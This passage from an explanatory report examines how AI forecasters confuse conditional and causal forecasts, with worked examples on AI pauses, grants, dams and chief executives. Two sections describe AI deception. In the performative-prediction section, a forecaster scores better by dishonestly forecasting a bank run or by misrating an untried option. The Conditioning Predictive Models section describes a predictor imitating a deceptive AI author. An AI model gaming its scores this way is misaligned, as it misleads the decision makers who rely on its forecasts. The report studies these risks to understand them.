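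Lee and colleagues already have most of what this test requires, including edited games and an empty condition. They would need to add the observational part, which they left out of the first release. Their list of future work includes asking about the same outcome under several conditions, though as a test of coherence.

It is less clear how far the results would apply to real policy. Across 30 models, rankings on ordinary Freeciv questions and on ForecastBench's data questions had a correlation of 0.43. Alexander argues for using the game anyway because the comparison between kinds of forecast may carry over even if the scores don't. A model that can't distinguish 0.59 from 0.28 in the game would probably fail in the same way on questions about legislatures, but success in the game would be weaker evidence of success elsewhere.

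### When the user only describes a decision

The wording of the five questions makes it fairly clear which number the model should give. People asking for advice usually don't make this clear, so a second version of the test should leave the model to work out which number is needed.

For example, one user could write that she rules the Komi, routinely reviews her defences every 20 turns, and cannot tell what her neighbours are planning. She asks how likely she is to lose a city if she builds walls now, and the correct answer is 0.28. Another user could write that he insures Komi cities from abroad and has just heard that the Komi have built walls. He asks how likely they are to lose a city, and the correct answer is 0.59.

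Both messages mention the same walls and the same outcome, so the most informative result is the difference between the two answers, which should be about 0.31. A model that gives both users the same number has answered at least one of them wrongly, and this error is detectable even if the model misjudges how dangerous the game is.

Without the detail about routine reviews, the model could reasonably take the question about walls as a sign that something may have alarmed the ruler, and raise its estimate of the danger. The test would then penalize a sensible inference. The message also has to specify what the user knows, because a ruler who has already seen the hostile army needs to compare 0.7 with 0.9, and neither 0.28 nor 0.59 would help her.

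Some versions should be ambiguous, such as "What happens if the Komi build walls?" A good reply would ask what the user wants to know, or give both numbers and explain the difference. Graders would have to read the replies, since no single probability is correct.

This version would test a choice that a chatbot has to make itself but that FutureSearch leaves to its customers, who choose between its conditional and decision tools.

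### Conditional pastcasting

Researchers who want real events rather than games could use pastcasting, which would mean taking conditions that came true after a model's training data ended and asking the model what it would have expected to follow. For a model trained on data up to May 2026, one condition could be that the US government orders Anthropic to withdraw one of its models in June.

This avoids void questions, because the researchers ask the model only questions whose conditions came true. They might still need 13,600 questions to find 204 that resolve, but software can write them. Paleka and colleagues generated 2,621 resolved questions from news about seven weeks of events in 2024, and fewer than 5% of the answers were wrong.

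The benchmark's questions have to come from news published before the condition came true. Someone who writes them afterwards will tend to choose consequences that made headlines, so a model could score well by assuming that dramatic conditions have dramatic results.

Leaks are another danger, because a model that can search the web may find out what happened. Yuan and colleagues limited their forecaster's searches to news from before each question's release. Disguising names and dates, as SocietyBench does, could also help and may have little effect on scores. Restoring the real names and dates changed the models' scores on yes-or-no questions by only one point on average. But that result comes from five stories that the models could read in detail. A short question about an unnamed government and an unnamed company would hide much of what a forecaster needs to judge why the government acted.

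Rare conditions also come true in clusters. The 204 that came true might stem from a handful of wars, crashes and elections, which would provide much less evidence than 204 independent events.

Above all, pastcasting can only score P(Y | X). A model that reads every action as evidence would do well on it.

### Real decisions made at random

Researchers need randomized decisions to score P(Y | do(X)) in the real world. Ordinary trials provide these, but when the model knows that the assignment was random, P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equal, so the trial can't show whether the model confuses them. A more revealing test would use settings where the same decision is sometimes made at random and sometimes by choice.

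Suppose a job centre has more applicants for coaching than places. It fills half of the places by lottery and gives the rest to the applicants who seem keenest, who may find jobs more easily with or without coaching. The employment rate among the keen group then gives P(job | coaching) for people the centre chose in the usual way, while the rate among lottery winners gives P(job | do(coaching)) for applicants in general. Researchers could describe the centre to a model and ask it for both rates. They would measure the actual gap from real people's outcomes, so they would not have to invent a confounder.

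Such cases are uncommon, and nearly all concern small decisions about individuals. Governments don't decide by lottery whether to pause AI training, for example. Hanson's proposal to reject some policies at random would create more cases, but only among policies the decision makers already favoured. The results of a well-known lottery may also be in the model's training data, so researchers would have to use recent or unpublished results.

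### The benchmark that FRI is planning

FRI may provide better evidence within a few months, when its experiment on conditional questions, which Alexander reported in November 2026, should have results.

FRI does not appear to have published the experiment's design, which will affect how useful the results are. If the experiment uses live questions, most of those with unlikely conditions will be void, and a few months is too short to score many of the rest. If it uses coherence checks or resolved questions instead, it will have their weaknesses. It would also help to ask people the same questions, and the new round with superforecasters would be a chance to do so.

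A benchmark of conditional questions would mainly measure whether models ignore the condition. A model could score highest on it and still mislead a policymaker who needs to know what a pause would do, by giving an accurate conditional forecast instead of a causal one. According to Alexander, FRI hopes to use Freeciv to learn whether models distinguish ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. That work is closer to the five-question test and would give better evidence of whether the models' advice is safe to use.

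## What would the confusion do to advice on policy and safety?

In 2026, most uses of AI forecasts for decisions were demonstrations or plans. For *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, FutureSearch's system forecast how 18 AI safety projects would each fare at three levels of funding. The forecasts cost $57 in total. One question was whether the advocacy group ControlAI would get 250 members of the European Parliament and of G7 parliaments outside the US to back its campaigns by the end of 2028. The forecast was 39% if a donor gave nothing and 70% if the donor gave the full $1 million. FutureSearch names no funder who acted on these numbers.

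Alexander expects AI safety to adopt automated forecasts early because many of its funders already take forecasting seriously, whereas politicians are hard to persuade. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving offered money for AI forecasting projects, hoping to improve human decisions. It then wound down its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, but it still supports important forecasting work through other funds, including its AI fund.

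The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sees strong potential for using AI to evaluate policies before governments adopt them, and to predict what would have happened without a policy when there is no control group. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports that Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants AI predictions to take her "up to the point of decision", with a person responsible for the decision itself. Alexander predicted in July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that political consultants would ask AI how an advert affects a candidate's chances, and that defence analysts would cite forecasts in favour of their preferred fighter jet.

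Nearly all of these uses require interventional forecasts.

### Emergency measures look harmful

The gap between the risk given a measure and the risk given no measure is the sum of the measure's effect in the worlds that have it and how much riskier than the rest those worlds would have been without it. In the invented pause example, a pause lowers the risk by 0.07 on average in the worlds that have one, but without it those worlds would have been riskier than the rest by 0.32. The pause therefore appears to raise the risk by 0.25. An adviser who treats an action as evidence will recommend against a useful measure whenever the second part outweighs the first.

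This is most likely with emergency measures, because officials adopt them only when they see danger. Suppose the legislators in the example never paused AI training without a shock. The risk given a pause would be 0.5 instead of 0.32, while the risk without one would stay at about 0.07. So the more strictly officials reserve a measure for emergencies, the more harmful it looks. A ministry that used these forecasts to decide which emergency powers to prepare, such as the power to shut down a data centre, might discard the ones it would need most.

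The bias runs the other way when people choose a measure because they expect it to succeed. A FutureSearch employee explains in *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* that a donor's gift is evidence that a project will succeed, because the donor would not have funded one that looked likely to fail.

Suppose 30% of projects are strong, and a donor funds 80% of the strong projects and 10% of the weak ones. Strong projects succeed 60% of the time with the grant and 50% without it. Weak projects succeed 20% of the time with it and 10% without it. The grant adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success for both kinds of project. But 51% of the funded projects succeed, against 13% of the others, so a donor who compared the conditional forecasts would think the grant adds about 37 points.

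FutureSearch, which sells an alternative to general-purpose AI agents, reports that these agents tend to make this mistake with grants, but doesn't say how often. Unless the prompt frames the question as a decision, the agents are prone to reason about "a world where the proposal is fully funded" and what else would be true there.

The error can also change which of two options looks better. Alexander imagines a Democrat asking whether the party should nominate Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president. A forecaster might reason that the party would nominate Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, only during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans. The forecaster might then give her a 90% chance of winning and Newsom 50%, even if Newsom would do better in any given economy.

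### Low forecasts can hide the need to act

Ignoring the condition causes a different problem. Suppose a dam needs repairs. It has a 1% chance of failing this winter if officials act and a 21% chance if they don't, and there is a 0.9 probability that they will act. The unconditional forecast is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%

An official who reads that the dam has a 3% chance of failing may decide that the repairs can wait. But the risk is low only because the forecaster expects the repairs, and without them it is seven times as high. A model that ignores the condition will give the same 3% even if the official asks about the risk without repairs.

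The forecast becomes more reassuring as officials become more likely to repair the dam. If the probability of repairs is 0.99, the forecast falls to 1.2%, though the dam is just as dangerous without them. Even someone who knows that the forecast is 3% and that the probability of repairs is 0.9 can only conclude that the risk without repairs is at most 30%.

Kayyem measures success in disaster management by "the harm avoided", such as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. That is the difference between two interventional forecasts, and an unconditional forecast hides it by averaging them. FutureSearch similarly calls the unconditional forecast "a blend of the branches" in its documentation. Policymakers can avoid the blend by planning for several futures separately. The Government Office for Science developed scenarios for this purpose, as Aldane (2026) describes in *UK government sets out five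 AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

Grantmakers can make the same mistake with good outcomes by funding whatever is most likely to succeed. Without a grant, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was the most likely of FutureSearch's 18 projects to reach its goal, at 78%. Full funding raised that by only 3 points, which tied for the smallest gain. ControlAI's chance was half as high without a grant, but funding raised it by 31 points.

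FutureSearch calls its forecast for a gift of $0 an "unconditional baseline". In the terms used here, it is an interventional forecast, because it assumes this donor gives nothing. If the donor were equally likely to give ControlAI nothing or the full amount, the unconditional forecast would be about 55%. Comparing that with 70% would make the gift look half as useful as it is.

Still, a low unconditional forecast is sometimes a good reason to be discouraged. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement has put much of its money and energy into. Astral Codex Ten gives their answers as 1% and 2.2%. If they assumed that the movement's campaign would go ahead, the chance of a treaty with the campaign is also about 1% or 2%, so the campaign can add at most that much. It could still be worthwhile if a treaty would do enough good.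 Alexander did not give up, and guessed that the question was too unusual for the forecasters to answer well.

### Publishing a forecast can change the outcome

Suppose the officials read the 3% forecast, relax, and become only 20% likely to repair the dam. The risk is then 17%, so publishing the forecast has made it false. If the forecaster publishes 17% instead, the officials may become alarmed and be 98% likely to repair the dam, which lowers the risk to 1.4%. When readers react this sharply, there may be no forecast that stays true once they have read it.

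Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it affects the outcome it predicts. Some performative forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of a forecast of high inflation, which leads people to buy goods before their money loses value, and their buying pushes up prices.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their own. If the newspaper publishes probability p, the true probability of a bank run becomes

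f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest if it equals the probability that results from publishing it, which makes it a *fixed point*. This example has three fixed points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. (If readers' reactions change smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one.) The table shows the probability that would result from publishing each of several forecasts, and the AI's expected Brier score (lower is better).

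| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well, though the bank probably survives after the first and collapses after the second. The AI gets the best score by dishonestly announcing that a run is certain. The announcement makes a run about 95% likely, and the more predictable outcome raises the score by more than the exaggeration lowers it.

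The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper that explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. Advice on a decision always violates this assumption, because the person who pays intends to influence the event.

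Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule of the usual kind avoids the problem in every case. In their simulations with a version of the Brier score, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. If the forecast's influence is limited, they can design rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. They show that this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes.

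Forecasting each option separately helps with part of the problem. The dam's risks of 1% with repairs and 21% without stay the same whichever the officials choose, so publishing both doesn't make either false. But a forecaster who wants a good score may still have a reason to lie, because only the forecast for the chosen option will be checked against an outcome.

For example, suppose project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has 10%, and a funder will pick whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the funder picks A and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. If the forecaster says A has no chance, the funder picks B and the forecaster expects 0.09. Nobody will discover the lie because A is never tried. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the general result to a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm. Funders could remove the incentive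 by sometimes picking at random, but according to the paper, people often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad options.

Whether language models would exploit any of this depends on their training. A model trained on questions about past events gets no reward for influencing those events, since nobody involved saw its forecasts. The risk grows if developers reward a model for the accuracy of forecasts that people read and act on.

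An honest model can still do harm. Suppose the newspaper's AI keeps revising its forecast to match how readers respond. The forecast will settle at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6, so a first forecast that is slightly too high could ruin the bank.

### Using a predictor to plan safety work

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a language model that only predicts which text would appear in the world. The model treats its prompt as an observation, infers what most likely led to it, and predicts what comes next. Information about a later time therefore changes its estimates about an earlier one. For instance, if people find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday.

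A model's inferences depend on the information it already has. Hubinger grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer from his moving away that he wanted to live near his family. A model with a lot of information about him might infer an earthquake, because it would have predicted a move made for a more ordinary reason. So better models can draw more dramatic conclusions from a surprising decision. A forecaster who understands Congress well enough to know that it won't pause AI training in an ordinary year will take a pause as strong evidence of a disaster, as Claude Opus 5 did.

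This matters for AI safety because researchers might ask a predictor for work that no one has done yet. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The model generated text saying there was no single solution, as an article with that title probably would. When they labelled the text a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model generated a purported full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just a prediction of what such a report would look like.

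A stronger model might make the more worrying inference that a full solution to alignment, if one appeared within a year, could be the work of a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues compare the request to showing a model an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would have been people, but in 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer. A model that inferred a deceptive author would imitate it, and the answer could be dangerous even if the model itself had no bad intentions.

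Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing a real solution this year and a deceptive AI has a 2 in 1,000 chance of publishing a convincing fake. Given that one of these has appeared, the chance that it is the fake is two-thirds. If the chance of a fake is only 1 in 10,000, this falls to 9%. Hubinger and colleagues write that "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe", meaning that the method is safest in worlds where deceptive AI was never much of a threat.

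A similar error could affect ordinary planning. Suppose a safety team asks a model to describe a future in which advanced AI has gone well, then copies what the companies in that future did. Suppose also that alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, in which case things go well 95% of the time whatever the companies do. If alignment is hard, things go well 20% of the time when companies make a large effort and 5% of the time when they make a small one. Companies make a large effort half the time, whether alignment is easy or hard.

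With these numbers, alignment was easy in 77% of the futures that went well, and companies made only a small effort in 43% of those futures. A team that copied the level of effort in one of them could do far too little if alignment is hard. In that case, a large effort would quadruple the chance of success.

The argument applies most directly to pure predictors, but developers now train chatbots to answer questions as well as to continue text. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how well their picture fits models trained on human feedback. They also thought the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of language models was to choose prompts carefully, so that the model predicts human work instead of an AI's. Anyone who uses a predictor should still ask what else would have to be true for the prompt to be real.

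### Reasons to be less worried

Models often write out their reasoning, as Claude Opus 5 did about the pause, so a careful reader can notice when a forecast answers the wrong question. Some publishers make this easy by including the models' reasoning with their forecasts. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, did so in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which gives forecasts from three AI systems next to those of human experts.

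This protection disappears when someone passes on only the number. FutureSearch's conditional tool returns one explanation for both branches, but the sample program in its documentation prints just the questions and the two forecasts. Readers of a long list may also be tempted to skip the explanations. The company says it checked the most important claims behind three of its 18 grant forecasts, and a busy funder might check fewer. FutureSearch considers silent failure, in which decision makers wrongly believe they have a causal forecast, the scariest kind.

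Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that much of the value of forecasting comes from making experts and decision makers think through a problem together. People who had done that would be more likely to ask why a pause had happened in the imagined world.

Another reason is that human advisers make the same errors, and policymaking without AI is often poor. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes how the UK's Ministry of Justice handed much of the probation service to private companies in 2014 without a pilot. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Slightly fewer offenders reoffended, but those who did committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. A forecaster with a moderate bias could still improve on decisions like this one.

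But a human adviser's mistake usually affects one client, and a second adviser may catch it. If thousands of officials and donors consult the same few models, they could all get the same mistaken advice, and asking again would seem to confirm it. People may also question a model's advice less. Alexander thinks many people who would dismiss a human's forecast of 11% as falsely precise would accept it from an AI, though he doubts that AI forecasters will do much to change public opinion on policy.

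Many decisions also involve little or no confounding. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, Sweden's National Financial Management Authority uses machine learning to forecast GDP. An official estimating next year's tax revenue can reasonably use an unconditional forecast, because the estimate has little effect on the economy. Confounding largely cancels out when someone compares two versions of a measure that officials would adopt in the same circumstances, such as a six-month and a twelve-month pause.

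The most important policy questions rarely meet these conditions. The OECD suggests using AI to predict what would have happened without a policy in cases that have no control group, but confounding is hardest to rule out in those cases.

Confusion about conditions is also only one of several sources of error. FutureSearch gave a Claude agent the same decision framing as its own system and compared their answers on three grants. For one group, the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude estimated a 28% chance of success without a grant, and FutureSearch estimated 11%. This 17-point difference is slightly larger than the 16 points that FutureSearch expected full funding to add. The two may still have agreed on the effect of a grant, since equal errors in the forecasts with and without funding cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

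Errors of that sort do less damage than confounding when software chooses automatically from a long list. Suppose a program funds the three of 18 projects whose forecasts with and without a grant differ most. Fifteen of the projects would gain 10 points from a grant. The other three would gain only 5, but they are rarely funded except by donors with private reasons to expect success, so their conditional forecasts differ by 30 points and the program funds them. Averaging many answers from the same model would reduce random errors but would not remove the confounding, and no one would read the explanations before the grants were paid.

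## What reduces the confusion?

The simplest way to keep a model from treating an action as evidence is to tell it that someone is choosing the action and wants to know what it would cause.

### Asking what a decision would cause

FutureSearch's conditional tool forecasts an outcome with and without a condition. FutureSearch recommends it for conditions the user doesn't control, such as tighter export controls. FutureSearch also has a decision tool, which takes an outcome and 2 to 50 options the user can choose from, such as grants of $0, $300,000 or $2 million. It is designed to reason through what each choice would cause, and "never through what your choice would reveal about the world".

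According to FutureSearch, the decision tool is its ordinary forecaster with one paragraph added to the prompt. In that paragraph, FutureSearch asks the forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who will decide soon and will be influenced by the forecast. It also asks the forecaster to treat each alternative as a separate hypothetical and count all the consequences, including other people's reactions. The paragraph contains no causal graph or list of confounders.

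The forecast should include other people's reactions, even to what the decision reveals. If a public grant convinces other donors that a project is good, their gifts are an effect of the grant. But the forecaster shouldn't become more optimistic about the project just because someone chose to fund it.

Users can replace these instructions with their own, but doing so deletes all the defaults. The sample replacement in the documentation covers publicity, other funders and timing. It leaves out the instruction to ignore what the choice reveals, so a user who copied it might bring back the error the tool is meant to prevent.

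FutureSearch expects decision forecasts to be causal only under four assumptions, which it drew from watching conditional forecasts fail:

1. *A specific person is deciding*, not a committee.
2. *That person supplies the context.* FutureSearch says only that it is hard to add value without context, but context also limits confounding.
3. *The decision is soon.* Otherwise a shock could happen first and influence the decision.
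4. *The decision is hard to undo.* Suppose a board that keeps its chief executive today has a 60% chance of firing them next month anyway. The forecasts for keeping and firing will be close, even if firing matters a great deal.

The fourth assumption has little to do with confounding. In the board example, the small difference is the true effect of today's vote, but a director might mistake it for the effect of having a different chief executive.

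Grants usually meet all four assumptions. A pause passed by Congress doesn't, and FutureSearch says it did not fix its own example of Claude Opus 5's forecast. The policymaker in that example can't decide whether Congress pauses AI training, only whether to back a pause. Suppose that backing it would make a pause half a percentage point more likely. Using the average effect from the invented example, this would lower the risk of disaster by

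0.005 × 0.024 = 0.00012

or about 1 in 8,000. Models' forecasts vary far too much to reveal such a small difference. It would be better to ask how much the policymaker's support would help the pause to pass, ask separately what the pause would do, and multiply. Even this is approximate, because one person's support may matter most after a shock, when a pause does more good.

### Does asking work?

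No one appears to have published a scored test of decision forecasts. FutureSearch's claim that they work "as well as a great human forecaster" is based on reading the forecaster's reasoning.

The evidence about the accuracy of ordinary forecasts is better. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a FutureSearch benchmark of 1,417 pastcasting questions, which agents research in a fixed collection of 15 million documents. The benchmark can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004. But pastcasting can only score a forecast for the decision that was actually made. The 18 grants in *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* have the same limitation. Their outcomes will be known by the end of 2028, but each project will have received only one amount from the donor.

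The experts Alexander consulted were not enthusiastic about simply telling a model to answer the causal question. Gui and Toubia's experiment on grocery prices comes closest to measuring whether this works. Telling models that the price was random helped some older models a great deal and others hardly at all.

*forecasting the way i think about it* raises a different objection, that asking a forecaster to "hold all else equal" is hardly forecasting. A world where only one policy changes will never exist, so nobody can score a forecast about it. This is a good reason to leave the phrase out of a prompt. An interventional forecast doesn't need it, because it includes the consequences of the action. FutureSearch explicitly tells its forecaster not to hold other people's behaviour fixed. If the user then takes the action, the outcome can count for or against the forecast.

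### Splitting the question by confounders

A user can ask for the numbers in the adjustment formula and combine them, instead of asking for the effect directly. In the invented pause example, the user would ask how likely a shock is. They would then ask how likely a disaster is with and without a pause, first assuming a shock and then assuming none. The user doesn't need to ask how likely a pause is or what a pause would reveal.

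The experts Alexander consulted pointed out that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. A forecaster could add variables such as whether the economy is already weak or the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to work through, but for an AI the only obstacle would be the added expense. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

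Potash's test offers a little evidence for splitting a question into parts. The two models that misread the question about charging batteries would have got it right by combining their own answers to its parts. But Potash gave the confounder in the question. In a real forecast, somebody has to find the confounders, and missing even a few can spoil the result.

Suppose the probability of a shock is still 0.05, but the news media report only 60% of shocks, and legislators learn about the others in secret briefings. A user who doesn't know about the briefings splits the question by whether the media report a shock. If they do, the risks are still 0.5 with a pause and 0.6 without. If they don't, a pause is a sign of a secret shock, so the conditional forecasts are 0.212 with a pause and 0.058 without. The weighted averages are

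with a pause: 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.212 ≈ 0.22

without: 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.058 ≈ 0.07

The pause still appears to triple the risk. With these numbers, the media would have to report more than 96% of shocks before the pause stopped looking harmful. Telling the model that someone imposes the pause regardless of the circumstances might prevent this, so combining the two remedies makes sense.

Splitting by too much is also a mistake. Suppose a pause works only by reducing the number of large training runs. There is a 0.4 probability of many runs with a pause and 0.8 without one. If there is no shock, the risk is 0.06 with many runs and 0.01 with few. This agrees with the original example:

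with a pause: 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.03

without: 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.05

A user who also splits by the number of runs will compare 0.06 with 0.06 and 0.01 with 0.01, and conclude that the pause does nothing. Users can avoid this by splitting only by things settled before the decision, such as whether there has been a shock.

*forecasting the way i think about it* calls for a way to capture how much of a forecast is "evidential" and how much is causal. Correctly separating the conditional forecast from the interventional one provides this, because the evidential part is the difference between them.

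### Forecasting the alternatives together

Both of FutureSearch's tools forecast all the branches in a single run, which reduces the random differences between them. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* tests how much this helps. It runs the same questions twice, on what eight large companies would earn per share in three years if their boards kept their chief executives and if they replaced them.

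In the first run, the median forecasts for Boeing were $7.13 if the board kept its chief executive and $5.93 if it replaced them. In the second, both were about 50 cents higher, so the gap stayed at about $1.20. For seven of the eight companies, the gap changed by no more than 30 cents between runs.

Comparing forecasts from separate runs would have been misleading. The ordinary forecast for Boeing, which didn't mention a decision, was $5.93, the same as the forecast for replacing the chief executive. Using it as the forecast for keeping the chief executive would therefore suggest that a replacement makes no difference. For Intuit, the same substitution would make the loss from a replacement look about twice as large, at $3.80 instead of $1.83.

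A confounded forecast can produce gaps that are just as stable, although FutureSearch finds the stability encouraging and says that the gaps reflect what the decision would cause. In the first run, the forecaster predicted lower earnings at all eight companies if the chief executive was replaced. This could be because changing leaders is disruptive, or because boards tend to fire chief executives when something is wrong, so a replacement suggests trouble. A forecaster that inferred trouble from a replacement would probably do so in both runs.

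FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* has the forecaster directly estimate how each scenario's outcome differs from a baseline. It compares possible successors to Mark Zuckerberg at Meta with a baseline in which he stays, and includes that baseline among the alternatives. If the forecast difference for the baseline isn't exactly zero, users should discard the result. It has always been zero so far, which suggests that the forecaster understood the format. But this check can't show whether the forecaster reads a scenario as an action or as evidence, because the difference between a scenario and itself is zero either way.

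The prompt also addresses that error more directly by stating that nobody has approached the candidates, so the forecaster shouldn't take an appointment as evidence that a search is under way. It also specifies that the handover happens "within the coming weeks" and that the successor accepts.

Such details can change the answer. An earlier FutureSearch study found replacements that would add value at several companies when a willing, named successor took over within weeks. When the condition was instead that the board decided to remove its chief executive and then looked for a successor, the forecast share price was lower with a replacement at all eight companies.

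### Reconciling linked forecasts

Users can also adjust separate forecasts afterwards so that they agree, but this doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Yuan and colleagues give the example of forecasts that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the change makes the second forecast more accurate and the first less accurate.

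Yuan and colleagues therefore reconcile forecasts using the reasons behind them:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one: its opposite, a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, and a series of broader or narrower events.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the news and answers each question separately, with its reasons.
3. A small Qwen model reads all the answers and reasons together and revises the probabilities. Its training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

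On 1,587 ForecastBench questions released after the training data, this lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. It also reduced three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Without the reasons, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Adjusting the numbers alone removed every contradiction but improved the score by only 2.8%.

The method doesn't cover the rules that link conditional and unconditional forecasts. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding more kinds of relationships in future work. Adding the law of total probability could catch some cases where a model ignores the condition, but it wouldn't make the forecasts causal.

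*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) formally proves that observing and intervening can have different answers within one consistent model. Suppose a hidden cause is present half the time, X and Y both happen when it is present, and neither happens when it is absent. X has no effect on Y. Observing X then makes Y certain, but bringing X about leaves the probability of Y at 50%. Both answers are consistent with the same probabilities, so a consistency check can't show which one a user needs.

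Enforcing the law of total probability on interventional forecasts can make correct forecasts wrong. Suppose half of all patients have a type of illness that a drug helps, and all of them take it, but nobody else does. The drug raises their chance of recovery from 20% to 80%, while everyone else has a 50% chance with or without it. If everyone took the drug, 65% would recover, and if nobody did, 35% would. Since half of patients take the drug, the weighted average of these two forecasts is 50%, but the unconditional forecast is 65%. All three forecasts are correct, so enforcing the law would make at least one of them wrong.

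### Training models on causal problems

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on invented causal problems with stated causes and probabilities. They tested it on CaLM, a benchmark of similar problems that require a number as well as a yes or no. The best training method was a form of reinforcement learning that used 3,500 questions and rewarded correct final answers in the right format. It raised the model's accuracy from 27.2% to 93.5%, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's much more capable o3.

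Some of that gain probably came from learning how to present the answers. A short warm-up on a few worked solutions was enough to reach 51.0%. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored only 5.9% without training. Weak causal reasoning does not easily explain that score, since the smaller Qwen3-32B got 84% right on CLadder. The gain was also smaller on average treatment effects, the type of problem closest to advice on a decision, where o3 scored 84% and the trained model 99%.

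Chen and colleagues also tested whether the skill carried over to altered problems. The change most relevant to advice was removing the sentence that named the quantity to calculate, since users rarely name it. Models trained with the two reinforcement learning methods lost about 3 percentage points on average and scored 89.6%. The model trained on worked solutions lost 31 points and scored 39.5%. The full-size DeepSeek-R1, without this training, scored 37.5%.

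The training also helped on problems that require adjusting for a confounder, where the best model scored 86.5% and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.7%. This is good evidence that training can make models less likely to read an action as evidence in formal problems. But all these problems stated what causes what, and the example Chen and colleagues print rules out "unmentioned factors". They didn't test whether the training improves forecasts about real or simulated decisions, and they don't present the model as a general-purpose tool.

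*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called *double counterfactual consistency*, which needs no answer key. A model answers a question, changes one fact and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. Users can filter answers by repeating the process until those two agree, which took about four attempts on average. Developers can also reward the model for agreement during training.

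Lin and colleagues tried both uses on six small open models. Both helped most on school maths problems with an added "if", where they improved accuracy substantially. On altered programming problems, they helped the Llama models but hurt the others. On ordinary maths problems, they added little or nothing to the benefit of seeing worked examples. A model rewarded for agreement may learn to repeat its first answer without reasoning about the change, so Lin and colleagues recommend stopping training early.

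For forecasts, this check has a more basic weakness in that it can't reward the right interventional forecast over a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the risk of disaster, then the risk with an imposed pause, then the risk after the pause is removed from the scenario. A model that ignores the pause can answer 0.076 all three times and pass. A model that treats the pause as evidence can answer 0.076, 0.32 and 0.076 and also pass. The method may still make models more careful about following a change.

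### What a user can do now

A user can combine several of these remedies in one prompt, although nobody has measured how well the combination works.

The prompt should specify who acts, what they do, when they do it, and what they already know. For example, the legislative aide could write that Congress will vote on a one-year pause next week, that legislators know of no recent shock, and that she wants to know what the pause itself would cause. Schwarz advises conditioning only on present facts or on decisions the user can make now, and this prompt follows that advice as closely as a question about Congress allows.

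The aide should also ask what circumstances lead to the pause in the model's conditional forecast, and how likely they are today. If the answer is that a pause would almost certainly follow a shock, as it was with Claude Opus 5, she knows that the forecast doesn't measure the effect of a pause. She can then ask for the risk with and without a pause in each set of circumstances and weight the answers herself.

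Finally, she should request all the numbers in the same chat, each with a label. In the invented example, before anyone knows whether there will be a shock, the correct answers are:

| What to ask for | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The risk of disaster, whatever Congress does | 0.076 |
| The probability that Congress passes a pause | 0.0245 |
| The risk if we learn that a pause has passed, or that it hasn't | 0.32 or 0.07 |
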